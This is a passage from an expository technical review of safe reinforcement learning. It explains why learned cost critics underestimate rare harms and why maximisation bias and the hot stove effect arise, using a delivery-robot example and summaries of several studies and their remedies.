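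Tappler and colleagues compared agents trained under two reward schemes. Under the ordinary scheme, an agent earned up to 5 points per step for moving right and lost points for time spent and 25 points for dying. The sparse scheme paid 10 points for each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy, with the same penalty for death. Because the other rewards were scarcer, they expected the penalty to weigh more heavily and the agents to play more safely. After 20,000 training episodes, the agents trained on sparse reward were less safe in all but one comparison. At one dangerous point, the sparse scheme produced safe play where the ordinary scheme had not, but it did worse at most of the others.

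Tappler and colleagues concluded that sparse rewards had harmed safety at most of the dangerous points. They suggested that training on sparse reward may have worked less well and produced weaker agents. This is plausible because, with their discount factor of 0.9, a segment bonus 50 steps away is worth only about 0.05 points to the agent, which is very little to learn from. In separate performance tests, the sparse-reward agents scored well below automatically generated runs until late in the level, though after 20,000 episodes so did the agents trained on ordinary reward. The safety tests also measured finished agents, whereas the corridor calculation concerns harm during the search. The result is consistent with the view that sparse reward is bad for safety, but it does not show whether the agents misjudged danger or had hardly learned to play.

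### A cost model that has never seen the harm

Keeping cost separate from reward does not make the harm more frequent in the data. Suppose the robot trains its cost critic to minimize mean squared error on accidents, which cost 1 each as before. On the shortcut, the correct prediction of 0.01 has an error of 0.0099, while a critic that always predicts zero has an error of 0.0100. Training therefore favors the correct critic only slightly, and on a batch with no accidents it favors the critic that predicts zero.

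Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, constructed the extreme case of this failure. Their method trains a policy inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the rewards and costs of actions. To enforce a cost limit $d$, it uses a Lagrange multiplier, a price $\beta$ on each unit of cost. The policy maximises predicted reward minus $\beta$ times predicted cost. After each real episode the method compares the measured cost $c$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

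$$\beta \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \beta + \alpha\,(c - d)\}$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. If the policy causes too much harm, the price rises until harmful actions no longer pay.

The counterexample has one step, two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. With an accurate model, the unsafe action is worth $1 - \beta$, so the policy switches to the safe action once the penalty weight $\beta$ passes 1. But suppose the model's training data never included the harm, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. The unsafe action is then worth $1 - \beta \times 0 = 1$ for any $\beta$. The policy always chooses it, the real cost exceeds the limit every time, and $\beta$ grows without bound. The measured cost shows that the policy is breaking the limit, but raising $\beta$ doesn't change the policy's choice because the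 model predicts no cost for either action.

The harm in this example is certain whenever the policy takes the unsafe action, so a single real episode of it is enough to teach the model. The failure lasts only until the model learns from such episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg's actual method keeps retraining the model on new episodes, which should end the failure when harm is frequent. If only one episode in a hundred had an accident, the new data would contain few corrections, and a critic that predicts zero would score almost as well as a correct one.

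Their experiments showed a milder error in the same direction. In 17 of 18 runs, the world model predicted less cost than the real system produced over the same number of steps. In a simulated *StarCraft* battle with no casualties allowed, the shortfall was about a third. The error there apparently came from the part of the model that predicts what happens next, not from a failure to recognise casualties, since the part that predicts immediate cost had an average error below 1% of the real cost. However, Shmueli and Shperberg had not measured how often the model recognises the individual steps on which a casualty occurs, which they regard as the test that matters for sparse costs.

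### Estimating a rare event from its common steps

The figures for the shortcut assume that the only way to learn an accident rate is to count accidents. For some problems a learner can do much better. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, compared direct counting with least-squares temporal-difference learning, a method that first uses recorded steps to estimate how often each state leads to each other state. It then finds the values that agree with all these estimates at once. For the probability $u(i)$ of an accident starting from state $i$, it solves

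$$u(i) = \sum_j \tilde{S}(i,j)\,u(j)$$

where $\tilde{S}(i,j)$ is the observed frequency of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $u$ is 1 at the accident and 0 at the safe end of the trip.

Suppose an accident requires six things to go wrong in sequence, each with probability 0.1 once the previous one has happened. The accident rate is then one in a million, and estimating it by counting accidents takes some 18 million trips for a standard error of about 23% of the rate. The learner can get the same precision from 6,000 recorded steps by starting 1,000 times at each of the six stages, recording only whether the next thing goes wrong, and multiplying the six frequencies.

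Cheng and Weare proved that such savings are possible for a broad class of problems. With $n$ states, the error of direct counting can grow exponentially with $n$, while for quantities such as an accident probability the variance of the least-squares estimate, relative to the square of the true value, is at most

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\, e^{(\log c)^2/\beta}\, n^3$$

divided by the number of samples, when there are many samples. The constants come from the conditions of the proof. The learner must start in every state with probability at least $\alpha/n$. Steps with probability at least $c$ must connect all the states. Longer jumps must be very unlikely, with probabilities that fall off at least as fast as $Ce^{-\beta d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of likely steps that would cover the same distance. (Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with the step size and the price above.) The states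 must also form a finite list, and the policy must stay fixed while the learner evaluates it.

The condition on starting states is hard to meet for a learner that explores the real world. In Cheng and Weare's simulations, the method worked well when starts were spread evenly over the states, but when they drew the starts from where the process naturally spends its time, the error grew exponentially with the number of states. For 80 states, the method usually failed to produce an estimate, even with more than five million samples. A delivery robot that starts each morning at the depot collects data of this kind, with very few steps from states close to an accident.

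Starting the robot in those states would lead to accidents. In the six-stage case, 1,000 starts at the last stage lead to about 100 accidents, compared with about 18 in the 18 million ordinary trips. The method greatly reduces driving, but here it doesn't reduce accidents. It is most useful where the starts are harmless, as in a simulator, or where earlier records already cover the dangerous states.

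The result also does not apply to the step-by-step rule that the robot uses. Cheng and Weare did not analyse updates made during the interaction, and they point out that such updates converge very slowly when the rare event takes a long time to occur. This agrees with the delay calculated above, where each accident affected the estimate for the turn only after many further trips.

In the original shortcut example, the robot goes from an ordinary trip to an accident in a single step, so the least-squares method can't reduce the number of trips needed to estimate the accident rate. It has only one frequency to estimate, which it computes by dividing accidents by trips. If accidents happened only after skids, and the robot could detect skids, it could learn part of the accident rate from skids that didn't end in an accident.

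## Noisy estimates: why the option that looks best is often overrated

The shortcut misleads the robot because accidents on it are rare. A learner can also overrate a hazard whose rewards are spread evenly around their mean, even when each of its estimates is correct on average. This happens because a learner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that chance has pushed upwards.

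The proof takes two lines. Suppose that the estimate for every action is unbiased, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(a)] = Q(a)$. Then, for every action $a$,

$$\max_{a'} \hat{Q}(a') \ge \hat{Q}(a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} \hat{Q}(a')\big] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(a)] = Q(a)$$

The second line holds for the truly best action too, so the highest estimate is, on average, at least $\max_a Q(a)$. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the result for minima:

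$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'} \hat{Q}(a')\big] \le \min_a Q(a)$$

The *maximisation bias* is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true maximum. It is zero only if a truly best action has the highest estimate every time. The proof does not assume that the errors are independent or normally distributed, or that the harm is rare.

### Ten bad roads

Suppose the robot finds ten new roads, each with a true value of −0.5, and also knows a safe route worth exactly 0. Its estimates for the new roads have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each road then has a 31% chance of looking better than the safe route. All ten look worse with probability $0.69^{10}$, or about 2.5%, so at least one bad road looks better than the safe route about 97.5% of the time. The highest of the ten estimates is +1.04 on average, so the robot overrates the road that looks best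 by an average of 1.54.

| Number of bad roads | Chance that at least one looks better than the safe route | Average estimate for the best-looking road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 52% | +0.06 |
| 5 | 84% | +0.66 |
| 10 | 97.5% | +1.04 |
| 100 | almost 100% | +2.01 |

More data reduces the error, but the robot needs more data when it compares more roads. If single trips have a standard deviation of 1, then 11 trips on a single bad road reduce the chance of a false-safe error to 5%. With ten bad roads, the robot needs 27 trips on each, or 270 hazardous trips in total. A robot that keeps taking the best-looking road will lower its estimate for that road, but another bad road may then look best. The robot corrects estimates that are too low less, because it avoids those roads (the hot stove effect).

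Comparing options also makes rare accidents harder to notice. Suppose the ten roads are all like the shortcut, with one accident in 100 trips, and the robot has made 100 trips on each. Each road has a 37% chance of a clean record, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record, and the robot's estimate for that road is +1. Over the 1,000 trips the robot will have had about ten accidents, which is good evidence that roads of this kind are dangerous. It ignores that evidence if it judges each road only by its own record.

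Overestimation does harm here because the noise is uneven. The robot has driven the safe route many times and knows its value well, but its estimates for unfamiliar roads vary widely, so one of those roads is likely to have the highest estimate. A bias that raised every estimate by the same amount would do no harm, because it would not change the order of the options.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same result the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated. If three projects are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

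The curse weakens as the projects' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made the numbers too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best project 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07. A decision-maker can therefore pick the best project and still overestimate its value. The overestimate matters little to a learner that only has to rank its options, but a great deal to one that compares an estimate with a fixed safety limit.

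Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision-maker starts with a belief about what such projects are usually worth and moves each estimate towards it, further when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the robot believes that unfamiliar roads have an average value of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With an estimation error of 1, it should give its own data a weight of

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2$$

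An estimate of +1.04 then becomes $-0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.54 = -0.19$, and the robot takes the safe route. The remedy depends on the starting belief. If the robot started with a value of +0.5 for unfamiliar roads instead of -0.5, it would adjust the same estimate to +0.61 and take the bad road.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state as that state's value, so it also passes the bias back to earlier states. Suppose that the ten bad roads and the safe route all begin at a junction, that driving from the depot to the junction costs 0.5, and that the robot could stay at the depot for 0. The best option at the junction is worth 0, so driving there is truly worth −0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, Q-learning gives it an average estimate of

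$$-0.5 + 0.99 \times 1.04 = +0.53$$

The robot now tends to leave the depot, even though the reward for that first stretch has no noise. At the junction it usually takes a bad road, so the trip returns about −0.98 on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation by this second comparison, between an estimate and the true value of the policy based on those estimates. By that measure, the robot overrates the trip by about 1.5.

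Learning one estimate from another is known as *bootstrapping*, and with noisy estimates at every step the errors can add up. If choosing the highest estimate adds an excess of $e$ at each step, the total bias $b$ settles where

$$b = \gamma(b + e), \quad \text{so} \quad b = \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias reaches 9.9. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes the same accumulation and adds that overestimates are more likely to spread than underestimates, because greedy choice selects them. In a table of values, $e$ shrinks with more samples. The errors can last longer in a neural network, because changing its prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others.

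### Double Q-learning and paired critics

The classic remedy dates from 2010, when van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates. One set chooses the next action and the other supplies its value:

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big) - Q_A(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learner chooses at random which set to update, and the two sets swap roles accordingly. At the junction, a road that looks good in set A by luck still has an average estimate of −0.5 in set B, so the value passed back to the depot is about −0.49 instead of +1.04. This is below the true maximum of 0, and van Hasselt showed that the method sometimes underestimates in this way, but it is about what a robot guided by set A would earn. Double Q-learning does not prevent the mistake at the junction itself, because a bad road still has the highest estimate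 in set A 97.5% of the time.

Neural networks weaken the remedy, since the estimates used to choose an action and those used to evaluate it are rarely independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes Double DQN, the widely used neural version, as only a partial cure. TD3, an algorithm from 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, and *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) extends this to any number of estimates. If the robot had two independent estimates for each of the ten roads and used the lower one, the chance that a bad road looked better than the safe route would fall to 63%, compared with 94% if it averaged them. *Maxmin Q-learning* explains that averaging a limited number of estimates cannot remove the bias entirely, because the average of several upward biases is still an upward bias.

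### Why predicted costs come out too low

A cost critic errs in the opposite direction. When a policy breaks its cost limit, training changes the policy to reduce the predicted cost. It therefore moves towards actions with low predictions, and some of those predictions are low only by chance. If $\epsilon_a$ is a zero-mean error in the prediction for action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

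This is another case of the result for minima, and it is one source of *cost underestimation*. The term means that a critic systematically predicts less harm than the policy causes. If each of the ten roads had an expected cost 0.5 above the limit, with the same noise as before, the lowest prediction would be 1.04 below the limit on average.

Noisy estimates can mislead a policy even if it doesn't look for the lowest cost. Suppose it takes the most rewarding action among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. An action whose true cost is above the limit can pass this test only when the critic underestimates that cost. If the true cost is 0.5 above the limit, the action passes 31% of the time, and its predicted cost is then on average 0.64 below the limit. The policy then takes such actions, and because the critic learns from its own predictions about what the policy will do next,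 the error spreads back to earlier states.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. Reward estimates remain useful as long as they rank the actions correctly. A cost estimate must also be on the correct side of a fixed limit, because the Lagrange multiplier from the previous section rises when the estimate is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the predicted cost is 23, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Shmueli and Shperberg's method adjusts its multiplier using the measured cost, but Wu and colleagues use the predicted cost, so an error in the critic affects both the policy's choice and the multiplier meant to correct it.

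### Measuring the shortfall

An experimenter can measure a critic's error by freezing the policy, running it many times and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 episodes for the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy and its critics on stored experience. On two example tasks, they found that the critic severely underestimated costs and the policy repeatedly broke its cost limit. They expected underestimation to be worse for algorithms that learn from stored experience, because earlier versions of the policy collected much of that experience and the critic must generalise from their behaviour to that of the current policy.

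Old data cannot be the whole explanation, however. Gao and colleagues tested two methods that learn from data collected by the current policy: constrained policy optimization, which limits how much each update can change the policy, and a Lagrangian method that adjusts the penalty on cost with a rule from control engineering. They averaged 1,000 episodes for each comparison and found that both methods consistently and substantially underestimated cost during training, across several environments.

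These results agree with the selection argument but do not establish it. The inequality above describes a learner that takes the minimum over actions. The critics that Gao and colleagues tested instead learn the average cost of whatever the policy does, so selection can affect their estimates only through changes in the policy. A critic can also start too low simply because a neural network's first predictions are usually close to zero. Costs are never negative, so those predictions underestimate the cost of any policy that does much harm. Gao and colleagues similarly observe in an appendix that a random starting estimate is likely to be below the true cost in regions where costs are high.

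### Correcting the critic with disagreement

Wu and colleagues replaced the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound. They trained $E$ cost critics on the same data, with the same design but different starting weights, and used their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$\hat{Q}_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \hat{Q}_C^{\,i}(s,a) + k \cdot \operatorname{std}_i\big(\hat{Q}_C^{\,i}(s,a)\big)$$

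Suppose that four critics predict costs of 22, 23, 25 and 28 and the limit is 25. The mean is 24.5, which is within the limit. The standard deviation is 2.3, so with $k = 0.5$ (the value that Wu and colleagues used on most tasks) the upper bound is 25.6 and the action counts as too costly. If all four critics had predicted 24.5, the action would be allowed.

A cautious bound can also exclude safe policies. To exclude fewer of them, Wu and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the bound and the limit. The penalty steadies the policy near the limit, so the critics receive more data there and their estimates move closer together. This brings the bound down towards the true cost. Without the penalty, performance swung widely during training.

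Setting $k$ to zero, which removes the caution, led to many more violations, and on two of the navigation tasks the policy never settled within its limit. Larger values of $k$ generally lowered the cost in training and in tests, but too large a value limited the reward. Wu and colleagues also trained the competing methods more on each piece of data. This improved their rewards but did not bring their costs within the limit, so underuse of the data does not fully explain the bias.

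The method also had fewer violations than four other methods on a commercial advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the constraint was a minimum return on each advertiser's spending. In the fourth week, 17.3% of cases violated the constraint, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods.

The critics can agree and still all be wrong. If the shared data contains no accidents, they can all learn to predict zero cost, and the upper bound is then zero for any value of $k$. This may have happened to some extent in PointButton2, a navigation task with sparse costs that Wu and colleagues used. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it did not overestimate the cost early in training on this task, although it did on a running task. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs.

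### Remembering where the harm was

Gao and colleagues took a different approach and raised the predicted cost near places where harm had already happened. Their method, called memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation, stores states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. It compares the current state $s$ with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory, $s_i^m$, and calculates an extra cost:

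$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance between the compressed descriptions of $s$ and $s_i^m$. The extra cost is highest close to remembered harm and falls quickly with distance. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, it is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. At a distance of 0.1 from each of them it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The method then rescales these numbers.

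The critic learns from the real cost plus $\beta c^I$. The method raises the weight $\beta$ when the critic's predictions are below the measured costs and lowers it when they are above. It also shrinks the added term towards zero with more updates, which lets Gao and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the true values. Their proof assumes a finite table of states and actions and, like the proof for Q-learning, that the learner keeps sampling every entry indefinitely.

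In four of the eight experimental tasks, a simulated robot had to avoid hazards or boundaries, and in the other four, a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds. The new method broke the cost limit much less than the other methods, at a similar or better reward, and stayed within it throughout training on the running tasks. The gap between predicted and measured cost also approached zero. However, the limit was 25 per episode and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a policy exactly at the limit would have accumulated a cost of at least 250,000 over the 10 million steps.

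To test whether any extra cost would make the policy more careful, Gao and colleagues replaced the remembered cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the predicted cost of safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't steer the policy toward the safe ones. The correction has to be larger where the critic underestimates the true cost by more.

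In another comparison, Gao and colleagues trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, just as TD3 uses the lower of two value predictions for rewards. This reduced the underestimation on two tasks but did not remove it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

All these results depend on the environment reporting costs without noise, because a single positive cost puts a state in the memory. A sensor that wrongly reported harm on 1% of safe steps would add about ten safe states to the memory in every 1,000-step episode, causing false alarms. A sensor that missed most accidents would leave out the most important states. For noisy settings, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected total cost exceeds a threshold, since a total over many steps is less sensitive to a single wrong reading. But if the threshold test relied on the cost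 critic, the critic's errors would affect the memory that is supposed to correct them. The memory also cannot be used to identify a kind of harm that has not yet happened, unless the designers fill it from existing records, which Gao and colleagues propose for self-driving cars.

### Sparse costs in navigation

In the most recent of the three studies, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tried to separate errors in the critic from careless exploration. They combined a new exploration rule with *truncated quantile critics*. A quantile critic predicts the range of possible total costs, not just their average. With 25 quantiles, for example, it predicts 25 values spread evenly from the mildest outcomes to the worst. Li and colleagues pool the cost values from five critics, sort them and discard a few of the lowest, which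 raises the average and so counters underestimation. For reward, they discard the highest values.

The method works well for costs that vary from one episode to the next, but it can miss a rare accident entirely. The 25 quantiles represent probability levels of 2%, 6%, 10% and so on up to 98%. On the shortcut, 99% of trips have no accident, so the correct value of every quantile is zero. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore predict no cost, whether or not the lowest quantiles were discarded. The critic would need more than 50 quantiles for the highest one to reflect the cost of the accident.

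The exploration rule pushes the policy towards actions that might earn more reward. When predicted costs are too high, it removes any part of the push that would raise the cost or lower the reward, and it shortens the push if the predicted cost would otherwise cross the limit. Both corrections depend on the cost critic, and Li and colleagues say the rule does not control costs effectively when the critic is unreliable.

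They then compared the full method with one version that used an older exploration rule and another that had the quantile critics but no special exploration. On tasks with a speed limit, where harm gives frequent feedback, the full method's exploration rule made a clear difference and kept the cost of collecting data within the cost limit. On the navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, all three versions performed about equally. The critics underestimated cost early in training, when the policies also exceeded their cost limits. Li and colleagues concluded that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is this underestimation, not the exploration rule.

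The comparison supports that conclusion, with two qualifications. First, the exploration rule had little chance to help, because the reward and cost objectives conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 navigation steps, and in one task in fewer than 2%. Second, Li and colleagues switched off truncation for navigation, because discarding values slowed learning when rewards and costs were both sparse, and trained the policy on an upper estimate of the cost instead. The navigation results therefore don't show whether truncation can correct underestimation when costs are sparse. Pooled quantile critics with an upper estimate were not enough to correct it early in training, but the critics' bias approached zero as training went on.

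Li and colleagues tested their full method in a driving simulator with the cost limit set close to zero. At an intersection, it had 12 collisions in 2,000 test runs, compared with 23 for Wu and colleagues' method, but it had 1,123 unsafe events while learning, compared with 739. The same pattern held in the other two driving scenarios. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so small differences may be due to chance, but a method that produces a safer policy can clearly cause more unsafe events during training.

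### Selection or missing data?

Cost underestimation has two plausible causes. The policy may select actions whose costs the critic happens to underestimate, or the critic may have trained on too few harmful examples to predict harm anywhere. There is a proof that selection biases cost estimates downward, but the size of the bias depends on how noisy the critic is and how freely the policy can exploit the noise. The results on sparse costs favour the second explanation. In PointButton2 and the navigation tasks, the expected trouble appeared early in training, when the critics had few harmful examples.

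But sparse costs do not always lead to underestimation. Li and colleagues found that when Wu and colleagues' method made 20 updates for every step of experience, as in its original tests, sparse costs quickly made the policy too cautious. Wu and colleagues' running tasks had used speed as the cost, which gives the critic information at every step. Perhaps heavy training on a few harmful examples makes a critic overestimate the danger, much as one accident on the first morning lowers the robot's estimate for the shortcut far too much.

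The two explanations make different predictions, which experiments could test:

| Experiment | If selection is the cause | If missing data are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second critic on separate data and never let it guide the policy | The second critic has little bias | Both critics are too low in most runs |
| Offer the policy more actions, with the same amount of data on each | The bias grows | The bias hardly changes |
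| Freeze the policy and retrain the critic on new data | The bias soon disappears | The bias lasts until the data contain enough harm |
| Repeat the whole experiment many times with a frozen policy | The errors centre on zero | Most runs are too low and a few are far too high |

The second critic would be the most direct test, but none of the three studies reports a test with an independent critic. Gao and colleagues used paired critics, but both guided the policy, so neither was independent. The remaining bias could have come from correlated errors, as they say, or from harm missing from both critics' training data. Wu and colleagues' critics were not independent either, because they shared all their data.

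The number of runs matters too. If each run contained only ten trips on the shortcut, there would be a 55% chance that six runs all had no accidents. All six critics would then predict no cost, and an experimenter would see a consistent bias across seeds. Without selection, the average prediction over thousands of runs would be correct, but selection lowers that average too.

Varying how rare the harm is would also help, but only if the experimenter controls for noise. A penalty of 1 on 10% of steps and a penalty of 100 on 0.1% of steps both average 0.1 per step, but their variances are 0.09 and about 10. We would therefore expect selection alone to produce more bias in the second case. The experimenter could isolate the effect of rarity by adding zero-mean noise with a variance of about 9.9 to the first case.

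Both causes probably operate in sparse-cost tasks, and each makes the other worse. In the example of ten roads with rare accidents, a few roads looked safe because the data contained no accidents on them, and choosing the best-looking road led the robot to one of these. An independent critic would help with the selection problem, but if its own data also contained no accident on that road, it would predict no cost there either. The learner then needs examples of the harm, and Li and colleagues suggest replaying recorded ones more often during training. Replay can increase a recorded accident's influence on the critic, but it doesn't help if no accident has been recorded.

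## Which mistakes experience corrects and which it leaves

A false-safe error should correct itself, because a robot that overrates the shortcut keeps taking it and collects the data that will lower its estimate. A robot that underrates a good road avoids it and never learns that it is good. On this argument, experience corrects the dangerous errors and leaves only false alarms, which are wasteful. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot one, or on a cold one.

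The argument works well where bad results are common. Where they are rare, the robot may go a long time without an accident, the effect of an accident on its estimates may fade, or the accident may destroy the robot.

### Two samples, then ten more or one more

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, reduced the effect to two periods. A learner first takes $k$ samples of an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If their average is above a threshold $c$, it takes $h$ more samples, and otherwise it takes $l$ more. It then averages everything it has seen, and the expected result is

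$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = -\left(\frac{1}{k+l} - \frac{1}{k+h}\right)\varphi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)\sigma\sqrt{k}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$, about 0.4 when $z = 0$. With two samples at first, then ten more after a positive average or one more after a negative one, and with $\sigma = 1$, the expected average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0. Denrell reports that 58.7% of the averages are negative. When $\sigma$ is 5, the error grows to −0.705.

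The learner averages its samples correctly, but it takes more of them after a good start than after a bad one, which biases its estimate. Suppose the true mean reward is 0. If the first two samples average +1, the learner takes ten more, and the expected final average is $2/12 \approx 0.17$. If the first two average −1, it takes only one more, and the expected final average is $-2/3$. The two starts are equally likely, so the estimate is too low on average.

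Denrell then proved that the average is too low for any payoff distribution, whatever its shape, provided that the number of further samples, $n(\bar{x}_1)$, always rises with the first average. If the true mean is $u$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\ \frac{1}{k+n(\bar{x}_1)}\right) < u$$

The covariance is negative because a higher first average leads to more samples, which makes the fraction smaller. Denrell's appendix omits the factor $k$, which affects the size of the bias but not its sign. A similar theorem covers learners with a fixed step size, like the delivery robot, if their starting estimate is correct. If a learner uses a plain average and keeps sampling, the bias disappears in the long run.

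A Bayesian learner does better, though not perfectly, because it allows for how little data it has. Its beliefs have no bias when averaged over many options drawn from the range it expects. If it could foresee that more data would lower its belief, it would lower the belief at once. Most such learners still end up too pessimistic. In Denrell's example, the options' true values have mean 0 and variance 1, so half of them are negative. With the same rule of two samples and then ten or one, 53.4% of learners end with a negative belief when the payoff variance is 1, and 57.7% when it is 5. The negative beliefs rest on few samples and so stay close to zero, while the positive ones rest on more data and can be larger, so the average is still zero.

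### Too low on average, too high when chosen

The previous section found that a learner overrates the option that looks best, and here it underrates options on average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed how both can be true. For one fixed option, sampled $N$ times by the end of the experiment, the bias of its average $\hat\mu$ is

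$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu - \mu] = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

When a learner samples an option more often because it looks good, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. This is true of $\epsilon$-greedy choice and of common optimistic rules when the experiment runs for a fixed time. But picking the option with the highest average afterwards adds an upward bias, so the total can have either sign. Ending the experiment early because the results look good also pushes the average up.

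*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) had proved the downward bias earlier and explained that lucky averages fall back toward the true mean while unlucky ones stay low. Shin and colleagues called that title misleading for practitioners, because the result holds only for an option and a time fixed in advance. An engineer who chooses the best-looking road for deployment after a trial has fixed neither, so they can't count on the hot stove effect to make that road's estimate conservative.

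### How $\epsilon$-greedy learners come to avoid variable rewards

In the two-period model, the designer sets the sample sizes. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found the same effect in an ordinary algorithm whose own choices determine how often it samples each option. They gave an $\epsilon$-greedy learner one option that always pays 0 and another whose payoffs vary symmetrically around 0. Although the two options are equally good on average, the probability that the learner picks the constant one approaches one, provided that $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero slowly enough for the learner to keep exploring forever.

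The proof follows the running total of the variable option's payoffs. While the total is above zero, the learner picks that option at almost every step, so the total changes quickly and soon falls below zero. Once the total is below zero, the learner picks the option only when it explores, so the total hardly changes. The total is therefore below zero nearly all the time. In a simulation where the variable option was slightly better, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, the learner still avoided it for a long time.

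This partly helps safety, because a learner of this kind abandons an overrated option quickly and returns to it slowly. However, the theorem assumes symmetric payoffs, with bad results as common as good ones. Haupt and Narayanan also simulated a skewed distribution, the exponential, and found the same aversion, but its rare extreme payoffs are gains, so most small samples from it average below the true mean. The shortcut has rare extreme losses instead, so most small samples of its payoffs average above their true mean.

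Remedies for false alarms also have drawbacks. Haupt and Narayanan restored equal treatment by adding a bonus to options with few samples, which sends the learner back to options it had dropped. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the hot stove effect but makes the learner more likely to stay with options that really are poor. A robot has to drive on a road again to learn that it was wrong to avoid it, and some of the roads it avoids really are bad.

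### When the bad result is rare

Under Denrell's sampling rule, each robot takes the shortcut twice, then ten more times if its average reward is positive or once more if it is not. The robots' final estimates average about −2.0, well below the true value of −1.01, as the theorem implies. Yet 88.6% of the robots make 12 clean trips and estimate the shortcut's value at +1.

The average is low because 2% of the robots have an accident in their first two trips and stop after three, with an estimate of about −67. So the learners underestimate the hazard's value on average, even though nearly nine in ten make a false-safe error. Denrell's theorem that most learners underestimate an option does not apply here, because it assumes that payoffs are symmetric around their mean.

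A robot that keeps driving the shortcut will eventually have an accident. Suppose it gives all its trips equal weight when averaging their rewards, never explores, and takes the shortcut unless the average is below zero. There is an 87% chance that its first accident comes within 200 trips and makes it abandon the shortcut for good. Otherwise, the reward from its earlier clean trips outweighs the loss, and it continues. On average, it takes the shortcut about 125 times and has 1.25 accidents before abandoning it, so experience corrects this robot only through the kind of accident a safe learner is supposed to avoid.

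Bayesian updating doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the robot knows that half of all such roads have one accident in 100 trips and the other half have one in 1,000. Its initial estimate for an unfamiliar road is −0.11. After 26 trips without an accident, the probability that the road is dangerous falls to 44%, and the estimate becomes positive. This probability is correct on average, since 44% of all roads with that record are dangerous. But a robot that makes 26 trips on a dangerous road has a 77% chance of seeing no accidents, so most robots that test such a road will wrongly rate it as beneficial.

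### People who learn from experience

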